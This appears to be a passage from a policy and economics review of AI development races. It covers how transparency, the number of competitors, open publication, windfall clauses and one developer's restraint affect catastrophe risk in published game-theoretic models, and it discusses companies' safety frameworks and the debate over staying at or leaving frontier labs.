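Better evidence would compare what companies did before and after a rule. If a new duty on specialists led general developers to cut the testing they did for those customers, that would support Laufer's account. For the disclosure laws, the evidence would be a company that used to promise more than the law requires rewriting its framework to promise only the minimum. A company might also put its effort into whatever it has to publish, but that is a problem of measurement more than of weak minimum requirements.

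A weak rule might take the place of a strong one, a possibility that the accord raises and neither model covers. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favourable to self-regulation. He considers a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and some leading companies to be in many ways a positive step, though it leaves other questions open.

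Taken alone, the accord probably helps a little. If outside audits make safety work more productive, Gan's model implies that the risk would fall, even after developers speed up in response. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", but Trump's adviser David Sacks, by Basu's account, treated it as if the job were done. If the accord persuaded Congress that no law was needed, and Congress would otherwise have passed a good one, it would have been worse than nothing.

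It is hard to establish that the accord displaced a law that would otherwise have passed. Trump was already resisting calls for new AI safety rules, so there may have been no federal law to displace. According to the accord's text, it may also eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations.

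## Do transparency and competition make AI development safer?

The state laws on leading AI developers mainly require them to disclose information. Economists generally favour disclosure because people make worse choices when they cannot see what they are getting, and they favour competition because a company with few rivals can charge too much and sell too little. Secrecy and market power are therefore distortions, and reducing either would normally help. But while developers are racing each other, both distortions may be slowing the race. Developers may have less reason to hurry if they cannot see how close their rivals are, and fewer developers compete in a concentrated market.

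### What developers know about their rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

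Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

The model compares three states of knowledge. Take two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n with n teams. Each team therefore chooses s = µ/(en), where the gain and the loss balance, or full safety if µ/(en) is above 1. Here µ/(en) is exactly 1, so both teams take every precaution and there is no risk.

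If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety to make up for their weakness. A team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, which is x/2 in this example. The more capable team still wins, but when both teams are weak, the winner has taken few precautions. The average risk is 33%.

When every team's capability is public, the outcome depends on the gap between the top two teams. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The other team can win by choosing just under 0.2, which gives it almost a 20% chance of success, while losing would give it nothing. To prevent this, the leader must cut its own safety to 0.3, so that its rival could win only by abandoning safety altogether. In general, the leader's safety is the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The gap is below 1 in three-quarters of these races, and the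 average risk is 42%.

The model's formulas give these risks of disaster for other cases:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest state in this model. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers can now measure working systems, so the practical question is whether they should also know about their rivals. Knowing about rivals can make development safer when enmity is low, as the second row of the table shows.

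### When public information is safer

In that model, even a tiny lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, instead let luck affect which of two states wins a race to develop a dangerous technology. A lead of k in a state's score multiplies its odds of winning by exp(mk), where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of winning is 52% if m is 1 and 65% if m is 6. As m grows without limit, the chance approaches 100%, its value in the earlier model.

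Making capabilities public has two opposing effects. If states learn that they are far apart, they have less reason to cut safety, because the weaker one has little hope of catching up and the stronger one has little to fear. If they learn that they are close, they cut safety to get ahead. The second effect is strongest when a small lead decides the race. As luck becomes more important, cutting safety gives less of an advantage, and close rivals quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability become more careful more slowly. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information only if m is above about 6.

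Learning about a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up, and the Cold War offers possible examples of both. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the United States had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Accurate information might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 instead showed American officials that they had fallen behind in a race that was still close, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme he had been content to let move slowly. These cases make both effects plausible, but nobody knows what either government would have done with different information.

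In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants who had fallen behind tended to take more risks, which gives some reason to doubt that laggards relax. But the researchers varied only the size of the risk, so their results cannot show whether participants would have been more careful if they had not known their position.

Whether public information makes AI development more dangerous depends a lot on how decisive small leads are. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe several ways a lead could grow. A popular system collects more data from its users, which helps improve it, and a developer with better AI can use it to build the next version faster. If these effects are strong, AI may be one of the exceptions in which public information is more dangerous, but it probably is not if customers readily switch to whichever system is currently best.

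Even where public information raises the risk, these models do not quite show a reversal, because publishing the information would not have helped a team with no rivals. For a reversal to occur, transparency must have some other benefit, such as letting outsiders check whether a system is safe. Developers can often provide that benefit without telling rivals how far along they are, as they do under the state laws, and they could give a regulator more sensitive figures in confidence.

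### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

Some information makes restraint easier. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a model of two firms to explain why.

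Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. Progress raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's. The danger comes from pushing the most advanced technology further, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If the danger is high enough compared with the profit from advancing, each firm wants to stop only if the other does.

If two firms can each see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops then knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue. If firms learn of a stop only after a delay, the first to stop falls behind while it waits, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster because each expects the other to keep going. Secrecy about internal research makes this more likely, because rivals cannot easily tell whether a quiet developer has stopped or is hiding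 its progress.

In one version of the model, endless racing can be self-sustaining when news arrives at a rate below

rα/(λ − α + β).

Here r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, λ is the danger, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh use r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which gives a rate of 1/15. If these are yearly rates, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years. But the danger in that example is extreme, which gives both firms a strong reason to stop. With λ = 0.11, α = 0.1 and β = 0.02, the limit on the average delay is three years. A company could hardly hide a complete halt for that long, so two firms that trust each other to act sensibly need only modest transparency.

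The firms need more transparency if either suspects that the other will never stop. In that case, better transparency can do harm over a certain range. Suppose that, in the example with the extreme danger, each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of whether a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, the firms can still agree to stop together at the start. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race until disaster, because the faster news tempts each firm to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will follow soon enough.

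Under the model's formulas, this harmful range exists in the example only if firms estimate the chance of a willing rival at between about 7% and 12%. Outside those limits, faster news either helps or makes no difference. Monitoring whether developers have slowed down is therefore a safer kind of transparency than publishing how close they are to one another. For instance, inspectors could confirm how much computing power a developer uses for capability research without revealing what that research has found.

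### How the number of developers affects the risk

Breaking up the polluting monopolist did harm because its market power had been holding pollution down. Gan finds a similar effect when more developers join the AI race. The first row below follows from the model's formula, in which a lone developer moves at the same pace as it would under a common rule, because it has no rivals to beat and takes all of the industry's hazard into account.

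| Developers | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Research share | Length of race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Each new developer gives the others one more rival for the prize and lowers the share of the hazard that each developer counts as its own. Most of the increase in risk comes from the second developer, which adds 47 percentage points, while the fourth adds 6. All these figures would be smaller if the technology were less dangerous.

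The table assumes that the total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers. Gan also tries assuming that each developer adds its own fixed amount of hazard. Every developer then counts the same fraction of its own hazard regardless of how many rivals it has, while the prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's total worth. Beyond three developers, the incentive to race weakens slightly, and each developer may spend a smaller share of its computing power on capability research. Total risk still rises with each added developer in every case calculated, from one to five, because there are more sources of hazard.

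In both versions, each new developer arrives with its own computing power, so part of the effect could come from the industry having more resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues rule this out by dividing a fixed pool of resources among the firms. More firms still mean more speed, less safety and a greater chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good. If a catastrophe will hurt a firm whether or not it takes part, it may as well try to win.

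The same critical number determines whether giving each firm more resources makes AI safer. In UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the research, Dziuda, one of the economists, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. The economists also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed.

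More teams usually make a race more dangerous, but there are exceptions where the danger is already small. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take most of the risks, and adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win. With e at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44% if µ is 2, but lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0% if µ is 4.

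Choi and colleagues find that competition can also make companies too slow to release new technology. In their model, two companies with similar technology choose between releasing it now and testing it privately first. Releasing early wins more customers, which may start a race. But an early release also shows the other company whether the technology is safe, so each may prefer to let its rival go first. This happens when private tests are not very informative and the technology is fairly likely to be unsafe. The model assumes that a company can withdraw a dangerous product before it does further harm. That assumption fits a faulty product better than an AI that has escaped human control.

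The evidence for all these results is theoretical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the competitive pressure they assume, in which a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. But no study appears to have measured how safety changes when a developer enters or leaves the market.

### A smaller prize instead of fewer developers

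A government could also make the race less intense without removing any developers. In Gan's model, halving the advantage of arriving early cuts the research share of three developers from 50% to 8%, and the risk from 75% to 49%. That is slightly better than removing one of the three. An early lead matters less when customers can easily move to a later and better system, so rules that make switching easier could have this effect. Such rules are ordinary competition policy, so the effect of competition policy on the race depends on whether it adds developers or makes winning less valuable.

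Developers could also agree to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this to the model of racing teams by having the winner donate part of its gains. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, with e = 1 and µ = 2, and the winner gives half of the prize to causes that both teams value as much as their own profits. This has the same effect on their choices as halving their enmity, and the risk falls from 42% to 23%. The benefit is smaller if the teams disagree about the causes, and a winner that had become very powerful might not keep its promise.

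### What happens if developers publish everything?

Competition policy usually protects some exclusive rights, such as patents, because companies would do less research if rivals could copy the results at once. In a race that is already too fast, less research may be an improvement. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every developer publishes all its capability findings immediately, so they all work from the same technology.

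When developers share technology, none can get ahead, because a discovery brings every developer's arrival forward equally. Working faster no longer improves anyone's chance of winning, so the contest disappears. Sharing also removes the hazard externality. A developer with separate technology that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only part of the added hazard. Once technology is shared, its research moves the common arrival date and the common hazard together, so it weighs the full hazard of a faster pace against the benefit of arriving sooner.

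The developers therefore slow to the pace that the best common rule would set, without anyone having to impose a limit, because giving up exclusive rights removes the reason to hurry.

In practice, publication would fall well short of this. Developers who delay publishing their discoveries or keep some research private gain a head start, which partly restores the contest between them. Foreign rivals could also read the findings without publishing their own, which the model leaves out. Gan therefore treats the result as a benchmark and does not claim that developers would stay transparent without enforcement.

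The model also counts only the danger of losing control of AI, not the harm that criminals or terrorists might do with published findings. And it assumes that developers start level, so publication never helps a laggard catch up. In a real race it might, and the earlier models suggest that this could be dangerous. Suppose partial publication narrows a leader's advantage from 0.8 to 0.3 in a race where e is 1, capabilities are public and any lead, however small, is enough to win. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the risk rises from 20% to 70%. Nobody seems to have combined the two models, but together they suggest that complete openness could be much safer than secrecy, while partial openness could be more dangerous.

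### How an openness rule can raise prices

Openness can also backfire for the companies that build products on AI models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an established developer that licenses its model to such a company, called a deployer. The developer chooses its fee and how much to disclose about adapting the model. Disclosure makes the model cheaper to adapt, but it also makes it easier for the deployer to switch when a competing model arrives in a later period.

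The deployer gains experience by using the first model, which gives it a reason to stay with the developer. When this effect is strong, the developer charges a low fee at the start, which encourages use and helps it keep the deployer later. If the government requires full openness, switching becomes so attractive that the developer can no longer hope to keep the deployer, so it raises its fee to earn what it can before the deployer leaves. The deployer may then invest less in adapting the model, even though adapting it has become easier.

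Xu and colleagues call the result an openness trap when the loss in the first period is greater than the later gain from cheaper adaptation of the competing model. This is a true reversal, because full openness would help if the fee stayed the same, but the developer still has the market power to raise it. The trap can disappear if deployers can take their experience to another model. Outside the conditions for the trap, the rule does no harm and may help.

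This finding is compatible with Gan's. Xu's model measures the gains to businesses and their customers and does not include catastrophe. In Xu's model, openness means giving customers tools, documentation and access, while in Gan's it means that developers share their research with one another. An openness law could slow the race and still make AI products more expensive, or it could do neither.

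### The case for competition

A single developer looks safest in the table above, but the model behind it includes only the developers' own gains and losses. It leaves out what customers lose when useful AI arrives four years later. It also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to people other than the developers, which a monopolist would ignore just as a racing developer does. Nor does it include what one company might do with control of the most powerful technology in the world.

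Customers have more direct reasons to want several developers. Xu and colleagues report that in July 2026 a coalition of AI developers, cloud companies and open-source groups defended models that anyone can download, arguing that they strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. These benefits to customers are real, although some coalition members have an interest in the matter because they sell or host such models.

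Concentration also carries risks. Choi and colleagues point out that if hospitals and banks all rely on a few AI systems, one fault could disrupt them all at once. They add that a leading developer might use its own AI to get far enough ahead to dominate the market. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues that concentrating so much power in a few companies is contrary to democratic principles. It also warns that leading companies have an incentive to under-report risks so that they can release models sooner. This incentive is a weaker argument against concentration, because much of the pressure to release models quickly comes from competition.

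A common rule would avoid part of this dilemma. In Gan's model, it makes three developers as safe as a monopolist while still giving customers a choice. But competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. Even the White House accord, which does not limit speed, may raise this legal problem because its signatories have promised to meet regularly and set standards. Gan suggests treating agreements about safety or the pace of research differently from agreements about prices and output, but accepts that the model is not proof that exempting the first kind would be harmless. Each developer would still gain by secretly going faster than the rule allows, so the rule would work only if others could detect this quickly.

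## What should a careful AI developer do when its rivals are not careful?

No common rule binds all AI developers, so a careful developer faces a hard choice when its rivals race. Each developer should be careful if all the others are, but that does not settle what one should do when the others are not. Its own restraint is a piecemeal fix, and could increase the overall risk if less careful rivals took the lead.

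### What one developer's restraint achieves

In Gan's model, three racing developers each spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Gan also calculates what happens if one slows down alone and the other two adjust.

| Careful developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all three slow | Share of the common rule's gain |
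|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

The last row is the pace that the best common rule would set. Restraint helps in every row, but less than a third as much as the same restraint would if all three developers adopted it.

Most of the benefit comes from the careful developer's own slower pace. Each developer creates a third of the hazard in this model, so the risk would fall to about 61% even if the rivals stayed at 50%. It falls further, to 57%, because the rivals also slow down.

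The rivals slow down because they have more to lose. With the careful developer almost out of the contest, each rival's chance of winning rises from a third to nearly a half, and a catastrophe would destroy that chance. But a lead also matters slightly more between two developers than among three. A month's lead now adds 1.9 percentage points to a rival's chance of winning, up from 1.7.

If the prize is small compared with what a developer keeps whether or not it wins, the second effect is stronger and the rivals speed up. With three developers, a slight slowdown by one makes the other two speed up if the prize is less than three times that amount. Gan assumes the prize is exactly three times that amount, so a slight slowdown has no effect on them. By the model's formulas, a near-complete halt makes them speed up only if the prize is smaller than what each developer keeps anyway.

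Even if both rivals responded by going to the maximum of 95% research, the risk would be about 68%, still below 75%. In this model, rivals can partly offset the benefit of one developer's restraint but cannot reverse it.

The careful developer bears most of this burden itself. At 0.06% research, it finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. The formulas imply that its expected payoff drops by about a fifth, even allowing for the lower risk of catastrophe, while the expected payoff of each rival more than doubles.

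These results depend on treating each developer as a separate and equally dangerous source of harm. If the danger comes mainly from whichever developer is ahead, one developer's slowdown removes much less of it. The model also cannot represent the harm done when a more dangerous developer replaces a safer one, because all three developers in it are alike. Finally, it assumes that a slow developer keeps its safety research and its customers, although real customers might leave for a better system.

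### How people respond to a reckless rival

The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some evidence on whether recklessness spreads. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. The winner received 100 units, worth £2, and each round paid between 0.6 and 2.4 units. A winner who suffered a setback lost everything. The risk of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

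The payoffs put players in much the same position as a careful developer. The table shows what a player can expect to earn by making the same choice in every round of a game of average length (nine rounds).

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109 | 61 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 49 | 27 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12 | 7 |

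When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, a player with a safe rival does better by always being safe than by always being unsafe, and a player with an unsafe rival does better by being unsafe too. (Mixing is also possible. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins the race at little risk.)

But a player's best choice is not always best for the pair. At a maximum risk of 90%, two unsafe players expect to earn 13.6 units between them. If one switches to safe development, their total rises to 17.6 units, but the rival gets most of it. At a maximum risk of 60%, the switch leaves the total almost unchanged at 54 units. So a company that matches a reckless rival may be protecting its own position without improving the overall outcome.

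After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted fewer unsafe choices at 90% than at 60%. The 10% group, which they added later, averaged about a third of a standard deviation higher than the other two, a modest effect.

The rival's last choice mattered more. For a participant who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 90% higher if the rival had just been reckless. But when the researchers allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about a third higher, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

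The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. In one analysis, when both players had just chosen safe development, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely significant, and was not significant in a similar analysis that left out the participant's first choice. A simpler analysis estimated the opposite effect, that players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be reckless.

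The experiment provides little direct evidence about companies, because its participants were individuals playing for £2, with no board, customers or regulator. The researchers did not control rivals' choices, so they cannot be sure that one player's recklessness caused the other's. At most, the results make it plausible that competitors copy one another, in which case they may copy care as well as recklessness.

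Fernández Domingos and Han then modelled which habits would spread if players imitated those who earned more. At a maximum risk of 10%, the most successful habit was to be unsafe every time. At 60% it was to start unsafe and then copy the rival's last choice, and at 90% it was to start safe and then copy. If two players who copy each other start with the same choice, safe or unsafe, they will both keep making it.

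### What companies say they will do

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, allows it to copy less careful rivals to a limited extent. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

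The condition about overall risk is second-best reasoning, since it depends on how much harm a weaker safeguard adds given what rivals have already done. That varies with the type of danger. If a rival has released a system that helps people make biological weapons, a second such system adds less danger, because those people can already use the first. Loss of control is different, because each system that escapes is a new source of danger. Several developers could also each conclude that weakening their own safeguards adds little risk, even though the combined effect could be large.

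OpenAI would largely be judging its own case, because under its *Preparedness Framework v2* the company's leadership approves or rejects recommendations about releasing systems safely, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published later for California and European law, describes the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of the company's approach.

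Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) on February 24, 2026. The new version removed what PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* describes as the company's defining promise. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world more dangerous if others continued without strong protections, because the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in *Responsible Scaling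 Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8.

OpenAI allows that a safeguard may become less useful when rivals lack it, whereas Anthropic claims that a pause by one developer could do harm instead of good.

People disagree about how large the change was. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends it and points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought the commitments were binding. Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about whether earlier commitments of this kind had implied that a developer would pause alone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word.

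How other companies react may matter more than the policy's wording. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, favors honesty about constraints over a promise that a company will not keep, but it warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, Anthropic will have helped cause the behavior it cited as its reason for changing the policy.

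### The argument for staying at the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes the broader case for taking part in the race. He writes that not building the technology gives up its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic therefore sought what he calls a middle way. It aimed to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that developers compete on safety in a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that when many organisations can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously, because the danger depends on their safeguards, training and willingness to hold a model back.

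Another reason to stay in the race is that a developer that falls behind loses access to the most capable systems. Safety researchers may need these systems, both to study and to use as research assistants, because findings from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this argument in *Against racing to AGI* but oppose the conclusion that people draw from it.

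This is an argument from the second best. It would be better if nobody raced, but since others will, it is better to have a careful developer among the leaders.

The argument assumes that rivals will not slow down if the careful developer does, but will follow its example on safety. Both can be true, because a company may copy a safeguard that is cheap or popular with customers and still refuse to give up its lead. If that is so, the race to the top will mainly spread measures that require little sacrifice, which slowing down does not.

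Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much good a careful developer's example must do to justify racing at full speed. If all three developers' safety research became 50% more productive, the risk in a race would be 59%, slightly worse than the 57% when one developer slows to the pace of a common rule. The careful developer's presence at the front would therefore have to make everyone's safety research more than 50% more productive. A developer much safer than its rivals could justify racing with a smaller improvement, since its own system would add less danger.

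### The argument for leaving

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, addressed an open letter to researchers at the leading companies, titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He accepts that there are "real reasons to continue", above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model.

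Bengio also rejects the arguments for racing. American companies say that China must not build such AI first, and each company believes that only it would use the technology morally. Bengio answers that neither country nor any of the companies is ready to build it safely. If he is right, it matters much less which of them is ahead.

Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon described an atmosphere in which people accept that the race is happening and try only to make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio replies that they still have a choice. They could, for instance, join LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

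A company that loses its most careful staff may carry on at the same speed with less care, so leaving helps only if it slows the company down, or strengthens work elsewhere, by enough to make up for the loss. Bengio and the people he is writing to disagree about what they can change. Those who stay tend to treat the race as fixed and think they can influence their company's conduct. Bengio thinks shareholders, profit and the race largely determine that conduct, and that people can do more about the race from outside.

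Some staff have taken positions in between. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that senior people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, agrees that competition causes every leading company to invest too little in safety. He left to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems, where he can still work on the safety of the leading models.

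### Is the rivals' conduct fixed?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum most directly challenge the assumption that rivals will race whatever others do, though they write mainly about states. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, and that winning may not bring the dominance people expect. They concede that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and argue that cooperation and perhaps deterrence can change what the opponent does.

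The usual case for racing treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. They illustrate it with made-up scores: 3 each if neither side races, 2 each if both do, and 4 for a lone racer against 0 for the side that holds back. If the rival's choice is fixed, racing always scores one or two points more. Now let q be the chance that the rival races if you do, and p the chance that it races if you hold back. Holding back has an expected score of 3(1 − p) and racing 4 − 2q, so holding back is better when

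2q − 3p > 1.

If the rival is certain to race when the developer does, holding back is the better choice as long as it cuts the chance of the rival racing to below a third. The exact threshold matters little, because the scores only rank the outcomes. But restraint does have to change the rival's behaviour a great deal, unless the catastrophe is so bad that the scores understate it.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider that last possibility in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe is severe enough compared with the advantage of winning, a state should pause even if its rival races. If it is less severe, in some cases the leader pauses and a less worried laggard races past it. Anthropic warns about this outcome, which occurs because the laggard has a real chance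 of overtaking and does not fear catastrophe enough to pause.

Events in late 2026 give some reason to doubt that companies' conduct is fixed. Amodei himself now argues that developers must slow down how fast they improve their models, and Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic's commercial interest does not refute the argument for staying in front, but it is a good reason to want somebody else to check that argument. Rivals also give up nothing by approving of a slowdown until somebody has to slow down.

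Amodei and Bengio both want a slower race. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses legislative principles that include a speed limit, which would apply to all developers. But Bengio does not expect adequate regulation in time. If he is right, a company that stays at the front while it waits for a rule may just keep racing.

A careful developer could also slow its research in the meantime without stopping it. In Gan's model, cutting research from 50% to 10% would put the developer about ten months behind its rivals and reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 68%. By the model's formulas, this cut would lower the developer's expected payoff by at most about 3%, far less than a near-complete halt would.

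## Can rewarding measured safety reduce overall safety?

A developer is likely to do more safety work if somebody rewards it, but outsiders can reward only the work they can see. Much safety work leaves little to show, such as the search for dangers that no test covers yet. This distortion is hard to remove, so rewarding the visible work may make AI less safe.

Suppose a developer can split 10 units of safety effort between tested work, which raises its scores, and untested work. A disaster can come from a weakness in either, so safety equals the smaller of the two amounts of effort.

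| | Tested effort | Untested effort | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bonus moves effort | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Bonus also adds effort | 8 | 5 | 5 |

In the second row, a bonus for test scores leads the developer to move three units of effort from untested to tested work. Its scores improve, but its safety drops from 5 to 2. A bonus for safety would help if the people paying it could see all the work and reward both kinds, so the effect here is reversed. In the third row, the developer hires extra staff for the tests and leaves its other work alone. The bonus then does no harm, but the extra effort achieves nothing.

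### Why the best reward can be weak or zero

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out how strongly to reward one task when the worker also has another that nobody can measure. It starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought the teachers would work harder, while critics thought they would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

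In the model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills (t₁) and higher-order thinking (t₂). The school values both but sees only a test result, which equals t₁ plus random error. It pays a fixed wage and a bonus of α for each point on the test. The teacher bears a cost, C, that depends on both efforts, and she increases each until one more unit would cost her more than it earns. The best bonus is

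α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of each kind of effort is worth to the school. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each kind becomes harder as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much harder each becomes as she does more of the other. The denominator accounts for risk. Test results depend partly on luck (σ²), and a teacher who dislikes risk (r) wants extra pay for bearing it, so the best bonus is smaller when the test is less reliable.

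If the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus equals the numerator of the fraction, which is the value of the extra basic teaching minus the value of the teaching it displaces. Each extra unit of effort on basic skills reduces effort on higher-order thinking by C₁₂/C₂₂ units.

For example, suppose a unit of either kind of effort is worth 1 to the school, and the teacher's cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂. The last two terms reflect that she enjoys teaching and would do some without a bonus. Net value is the value of her work to the school minus her cost.

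| Bonus | Basic skills | Higher-order thinking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The best bonus here is 0.5. A bonus of 1, the full value of the work, would be best if basic skills were her only task, but it is no better than no bonus in this case, and a larger one would be worse than none.

If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier (C₁₂ = −½), the best bonus is 1.5. At the other extreme, if both draw on the same limited attention and only the total matters to the teacher, she will put all her effort into the measured task for even a tiny bonus. The best bonus is then zero if the school cannot do without the other task. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why homeowners seldom pay builders extra for finishing on time, since a builder in a hurry might neglect the details.

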